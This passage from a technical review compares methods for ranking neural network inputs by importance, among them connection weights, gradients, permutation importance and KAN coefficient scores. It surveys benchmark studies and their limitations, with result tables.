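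| x1, x3, x2 (correct for this network) | 0 | 0 |
| x2, x3, x1 | 0 | 0 |
| x3, x1, x2 | 0 | 0.25 |

All three rankings, including the one that puts the unused input first, get the same result when only their top two inputs are kept. Removing each ranking's top input favours a wrong ranking, because x3 is the only input that the others can't replace.

### A dispute among ecologists

In 2003, Gevrey and colleagues compared eight ways of measuring the importance of a network's inputs, using a real ecological dataset. Olden and colleagues objected that nobody knew the true importance of the inputs in that dataset, so the comparison couldn't show which method was accurate. They instead simulated data with known relationships and compared each method's ranking with the true one.

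Connection weights had an average similarity of 0.92 to the true ranking, compared with between 0.28 and 0.74 for the other methods. Only connection weights consistently put all the inputs in the right order. The other methods identified the first few important inputs or none. Garson's algorithm did worst, although ecologists used it more than any other method.

Connection weights have an advantage when relationships are close to linear, because they can then nearly equal the network's true slopes. But they can fail completely when a relationship is symmetric. For example, a network can compute the absolute value of x as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The connection weight of x is then 1·1 + (−1)·1 = 0, even though the output depends only on x. The 0.92 figure is therefore good evidence for relationships like the simulated ones, but it may not hold for strongly curved ones. Connection weights also did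 less well in the simulations by Fischer and by Kingston and colleagues.

### Relevant inputs hidden among noise

Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2024), in *A quantitative benchmark of neural network feature selection methods*, designed data that no linear method could classify. Four of their datasets have 1,000 examples each, with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and two equally common classes:

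- RING: an example is positive if its first two inputs, plotted as a point, lie close to a circle.
- XOR: an example is positive if exactly one of two inputs is above 0.5.
- RING+XOR: an example is positive if it meets either condition, with a separate pair of inputs for each.
- RING+XOR+SUM: an example can also be positive because two further inputs have a large sum, after some added noise.

The researchers added noise inputs to bring the total to as many as 2,048. For a dataset with p relevant inputs, a method's score was the share of them that it ranked in the top p. The table shows average scores over all dataset sizes, in percent. These averages include the case without noise inputs, where every method scores 100, so even a random order would average 18 to 25 percent.

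| Method | RING | XOR | RING+XOR | RING+XOR+SUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order (calculated) | 18 | 18 | 20 | 25 |
| Mean absolute gradient | 31.8 | 57.6 | 34.6 | 53.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 30.3 | 56.8 | 34.2 | 53.6 |
| Permutation | 30.3 | 57.6 | 33.3 | 52.5 |
| LassoNet | 34.8 | 81.8 | 44.6 | 64.2 |
| Random forest | 100 | 54.5 | 88.8 | 85.3 |
| Mutual information | 92.6 | 18.2 | 39.6 | 40.8 |

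Gradients and permutation differ by less than two points on each of the first four datasets. The fifth dataset simulated a web of causes and effects in which seven inputs caused the target. Gradients placed 14.3 percent of these inputs in the top seven, and permutation placed 11.9 percent. These percentages amount to totals of six and five inputs over the six rounds of cross-validation.

The near tie may come partly from how Passemiers and colleagues computed the permutation score. They took the absolute change for each example and then averaged, so a noise input scores above zero whenever the network responds to it. The usual score is the rise in average error. On new examples, that averages zero for a noise input, so using it might have identified more of the relevant inputs.

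Much of the failure came from the networks themselves. With more than 32 inputs, they predicted the RING classes little better than chance. In a separate test with 64 noise inputs and no relevant ones, a network could fit all 1,000 training labels. A score that ranks noise inputs highly in such a network may accurately describe how it makes its predictions. Even with an automated search for better training settings, the area under the ROC curve reached only 0.570 on RING and 0.576 on XOR, where 0.5 is guessing.

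LassoNet, which ties each input's first-layer weights to a single coefficient, did best on XOR. It found both relevant inputs at every size up to 512 inputs, but its average implies that it found neither at 1,024 or 2,048. It was also the only network tested that did not fit pure noise even with 2,048 inputs, probably because it uses cross-validation to decide how many inputs to keep. Its advantage could therefore come from better training rather than a better way of using the weights to rank inputs. Passemiers and colleagues did not test column norms in ordinary networks.

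The random forest's results depend heavily on the formula. In RING, each relevant input carries some information about the class on its own, so a decision tree can improve its predictions by splitting on either one. In XOR, neither input is informative alone, so the first split doesn't help. For the same reason, mutual information, which scores each input separately, falls from 92.6 percent on RING to chance on XOR.

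Training settings can matter more than the choice of score. *How good Neural Networks interpretation methods really are?* (Passemiers, Folco and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the benchmark, used a weight decay of 0.01 instead of the later version's 0.00001. With that setting, gradients scored 25.8 percent on RING, six points lower than in the later version, and 56.1 percent on RING+XOR+SUM, two points higher.

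The 2024 benchmark also included 11 real datasets. On each, the researchers trained a new random forest with each method's top inputs. Among the 21 methods, the random forest's own ranking had the best average position, 6.3, followed by LassoNet with 7.2 and gradient times input with 7.5. Plain gradients averaged 11.0 and permutation 11.4.

These positions exaggerate the differences between methods. On handwritten digits, most methods scored 0.997 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers also gave the lowest rank to any method that ran for more than three days. The methods differed most clearly on Madelon, an artificial dataset where only 20 of the 500 inputs are relevant. The random forest scored 0.965 and LassoNet 0.950, compared with 0.613 for gradients and 0.606 for permutation. The new model was also a random forest, which may have favoured the inputs that a random forest chose.

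Gradients were much faster. They took 4 seconds on average, and permutation took 499.

### First-layer weights against gradients

*Unveiling the Power of Sparse Neural Networks for Feature Selection* (Atashgahi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) directly compares a first-layer score with a gradient-based one. The first-layer score is the sum of the absolute weights leaving an input, not the column norm. The gradient-based score is the mean absolute gradient, summed over the network's outputs.

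*Supervised Feature Selection with Neuron Evolution in Sparse Neural Networks* (2023) kept the top 100 inputs on each of 18 datasets and trained a support vector machine on them. It used this classifier, which is not a neural network, because a neural classifier could give an unfair advantage to inputs chosen by neural methods.

With ordinary networks, gradients led to higher accuracy on nine datasets and weights on eight, with one tie. Accuracy averaged 85.5 percent with gradients and 85.7 percent with weights. The table shows six of the datasets.

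| Dataset | Accuracy with weights | Accuracy with gradients |
|---|---|---|
| RELATHE (text) | 74.5% | 80.2% |
| BASEHOCK (text) | 90.0% | 92.8% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| Yale (faces) | 70.0% | 63.9% |
| Lymphoma (biological) | 70.0% | 64.5% |
| Madelon (artificial) | 84.4% | 81.5% |

Gradients did better on all three text datasets and all three handwriting datasets, while weights did better on all three datasets of faces and objects. The biological results are less reliable because the datasets are small. Lymphoma has 96 examples, with a fifth used for testing, so the gap of 5.5 points is about one example per test.

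Atashgahi and colleagues also trained sparse networks, which have only some of the usual connections. With their preferred training method, gradients did better than weights on 12 of the 18 datasets, and they conclude that gradients are generally the better choice. In their simulations with 100 informative inputs out of 200, however, weights found more of the informative inputs than gradients did. This was true with both 1,000 and 10,000 examples, in both ordinary and sparse networks.

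All the accuracies above come from scores summed over the whole training run. When the researchers scored only the network at the last training step, accuracy on BASEHOCK fell from 90.0 to 74.3 percent for weights and from 92.8 to 85.3 percent for gradients. With these last-step scores, gradients did better on ten of the 18 datasets and weights on eight. Someone who has only a finished network can therefore expect lower accuracy on some datasets than reported above.

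### Penalising weights or penalising gradients

In *A Performance-Driven Benchmark for Feature Selection in Tabular Deep Learning*, Cherepanova, Levin and colleagues (2023) compared penalties applied during training, including group lasso and a method they call Deep Lasso. Group lasso penalises the first-layer column norms, and Deep Lasso penalises the gradient of the loss with respect to each input. After training, they ranked the inputs by the quantity each method penalised.

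They took 12 real datasets and added noise inputs, noisy copies of existing inputs, or products of two existing inputs. For each dataset, they then kept as many top-ranked inputs as it originally had and trained new networks on them. The table shows each method's average rank among the nine or ten options tested, where 1 is best.

| Added inputs | Share of all inputs | Group lasso on columns | Deep Lasso | XGBoost (boosted trees) |
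|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 50% | 4.91 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Noise | 75% | 4.41 | 2.33 | 2.08 |
| Noisy copies | 50% | 4.75 | 2.58 | 2.67 |
| Noisy copies | 75% | 3.25 | 1.42 | 2.58 |
| Products | 50% | 3.92 | 2.67 | 3.83 |
| Products | 75% | 3.33 | 2.17 | 5.00 |

Deep Lasso beat the column penalty in every row, and also when the new model was a transformer. Adaptive group lasso, which Dinh and Ho had proved consistent under certain assumptions, beat ordinary group lasso in five of the six rows but never beat Deep Lasso.

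The differences in performance were often small. With 75 percent noisy copies, for example, accuracy on a particle physics dataset was 81.1 percent with the column penalty and 81.3 percent with Deep Lasso. The two penalties produce different networks, so the experiment compares two ways of training a network rather than two ways of ranking the inputs of the same trained network.

Ranking inputs by weight doesn't always beat choosing them at random. *Model-based feature selection for neural networks* (2023) compared four ways of selecting from 784 inputs. In one comparison, its own optimisation method did best, random selection came second and ranking by weight came third. If the inputs are pixels, random selection may have done well because a random set is spread across the image, and neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information.

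### Keeping the worst inputs

A good ranking should put useful inputs at the top and useless ones at the bottom. Varma tested this by training new networks on the top 10 percent of inputs and, separately, on the bottom 10 percent. He compared his trainable input gates with gradients and permutation importance. Each cell gives the accuracy with the top inputs, then with the bottom ones.

| Dataset | Input gates | Gradients | Permutation | Random inputs (average) |
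|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone sensors | 97.6% / 65.4% | 93.2% / 57.4% | 91.7% / 81.4% | 50.4% |
| Spoken letters | 90.0% / 41.1% | 84.1% / 49.8% | 78.7% / 70.0% | 76.6% |
| Handwritten digits | 94.1% / 13.4% | 88.0% / 15.3% | 89.3% / 86.7% | 71.4% |

The gates did best with the top inputs on all three datasets. They had an advantage in this test because Varma removed inputs in steps and trained the network between steps. Once a network has lost one of two overlapping inputs, it can rely more on the other, so the gates select a set of inputs that work together. Gradients and permutation importance instead score each input in a network that still has all the others.

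Permutation importance put useful digit pixels at both ends of its ranking. Varma attributes this to correlated inputs, which split importance between them. Negative scores may also have contributed. A pixel that is always black scores exactly zero, so it ranks above any pixel that the network uses but that scores slightly below zero by chance.

His gradient-based score averages the slopes before taking the absolute value, so positive and negative slopes cancel. The mean absolute gradient might have done better. The phone sensor results also look odd, because random inputs did worse on average than the lowest-ranked inputs from every method. Some of the networks with random inputs may have trained badly.

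### Four scores for Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

Akazan and Mbingui tested their four KAN scores on four classification and four regression datasets. KAN-L1 and KAN-L2 measure the spline coefficients, KAN-SI is the mean absolute gradient corrected for units, and KAN-KO is the rise in loss after setting an input's functions to zero. They kept the top 20, 40 or 60 percent of inputs and trained new, non-KAN models on them.

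The table shows some of the results with 60 percent of the inputs. The regression results are R² values, the share of variance explained. The classification results, for breast cancer and wine, are F1 scores, which combine false positives and missed cases into a number between 0 and 1.

| Dataset and new model | All inputs | KAN-L1 | KAN-L2 | KAN-SI | KAN-KO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices, ridge regression | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
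| California house prices, random forest | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Diabetes, XGBoost | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Diamond prices, XGBoost | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Breast cancer, XGBoost | 0.972 | 0.977 | 0.975 | 0.970 | 0.975 |
| Wine, random forest | 0.983 | 0.968 | 0.968 | 0.978 | 0.984 |

On the house price data, how well KAN-L1 appeared to work depended heavily on the new model. The inputs KAN-L1 selected halved the accuracy of ridge regression but gave the random forest its best result. They must have carried most of the information, but in a form that a linear model couldn't use.

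In regression, KAN-L1 removed inputs that were more useful than those the other methods removed. Akazan and Mbingui say that it "over-prunes", but it didn't remove more inputs than the others, because every method kept the same number, such as six of the ten in the diabetes data. On diabetes, KAN-L1 had the lowest result of the four scores with all four new models.

One possible reason is that KAN-L1 gives too much weight to many small coefficients. With ten inputs, the KAN had 21 hidden units and eight coefficients per edge function, so each input had 168 coefficients. Suppose a useful input has two coefficients of 1 and the rest zero, while a useless input has 168 coefficients of 0.05 left over from noise. The absolute values sum to 2 for the useful input and 8.4 for the useless one, so KAN-L1 would rank the useless input higher.

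| Score | Useful input | Useless input |
|---|---|---|
| KAN-L1 | 2 | 8.4 |
| KAN-L2 | 1.41 | 0.65 |

KAN-L1 ranks the useless input first, while KAN-L2 ranks the useful one first. Akazan and Mbingui added noise to the starting coefficients and trained with default optimiser settings, which normally include no weight decay, so some of that noise could have survived training. The diabetes dataset has only 442 examples, which would also leave more noise in the trained coefficients. A few wrong choices would do less harm in datasets with many overlapping inputs.

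Which method does best also depends on how many inputs are kept. On the breast cancer data, KAN-KO chose the best inputs for one type of boosted tree model when 60 percent were kept, but its average over the three percentages was poor. On images of digits, KAN-L2 reached only about 83 percent accuracy with the top 10 percent of inputs, while many other methods reached 95 to 98 percent. With 30 to 40 percent of the inputs, nearly all methods reached 99 percent or more, too close to rank them.

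### Stability between training sets

Akazan and Mbingui also measured how consistently each score chose the same inputs. They split the data into five parts, left out one part at a time, and compared the top 40 percent of inputs from the five runs. Their measure, Jaccard similarity, is the number of inputs that two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. The digits dataset has 64 inputs, so each set has 25, and two random sets would have a similarity of about 0.24.

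| Score | Similarity on digits | Inputs shared by two typical sets |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0.86 | 23 of 25 |
| KAN-L1 | 0.85 | 23 of 25 |
| KAN-SI | 0.72 | 21 of 25 |
| KAN-L2 | 0.62 | 19 of 25 |
| KAN-KO | 0.49 | 16 of 25 |
| Permutation importance in a random forest | 0.45 | 16 of 25 |

On the diamond prices, all four KAN scores had a similarity of about 1.

These figures probably overstate stability, because any two of the five training sets share three-quarters of their examples. The researchers also used fixed random seeds. If each run started from the same coefficients, leftover starting noise would be the same every time and would make the coefficient scores look more consistent. A stable ranking also isn't necessarily useful. KAN-L1 was the most stable KAN score on digits but the least useful on diabetes.

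### Accuracy is not faithfulness

Training new models on the chosen inputs shows whether those inputs are useful for prediction, but not whether the original network used them. In the example with identical inputs, a ranking can put an unused copy first and still lead to perfect predictions. A faithful ranking of a badly trained network's inputs can also lead to poor predictions. The test result doesn't depend on the order of the inputs within the chosen set.

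In Akazan and Mbingui's breast cancer network, the later layers reverse the direction of two first-layer effects. The first-layer response to one measurement of the cell nuclei is V-shaped, with its lowest values near the middle of the range, where the network's score for cancer is highest. The first-layer response to another measurement falls steadily while the score for cancer rises. No test of a new model's accuracy would reveal these reversals.

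Testing whether a ranking is faithful to the original network requires changing the network's inputs and comparing the resulting changes in its outputs with the ranking. Simulated data can also help, but only after a check that the network has learned the true relationship.

| Study | Standard | Methods | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olden and colleagues | Known order in simulated data | Connection weights, Garson and others | 0.92 for connection weights, 0.28 to 0.74 for the others | May not apply to strongly curved relationships |
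| Passemiers and colleagues | Known inputs among noise, and accuracy on real data | Gradients, permutation, LassoNet, random forest and others | Gradients and permutation nearly tie, and random forests do best except on XOR | Networks often failed to learn the task |
| Atashgahi and colleagues | Accuracy on 18 datasets, and known inputs in one simulation | First-layer weights and gradients | Nearly even in ordinary networks, with weights ahead in larger simulations | Main results need scores from the whole of training |
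| Cherepanova and colleagues | Accuracy of new networks | Penalties on columns and gradients, trees and others | The gradient penalty beats the column penalty | Each penalty produces a different network |
| Varma | Accuracy with the top and bottom inputs | Input gates, gradients and permutation | Gates do best with the top inputs | Opposite slopes cancel in the gradient-based score |
| Akazan and Mbingui | Accuracy of new models on eight datasets | Four KAN scores and standard methods | Mixed, with KAN-L1 weak on some regression tasks | The new models are not KANs |
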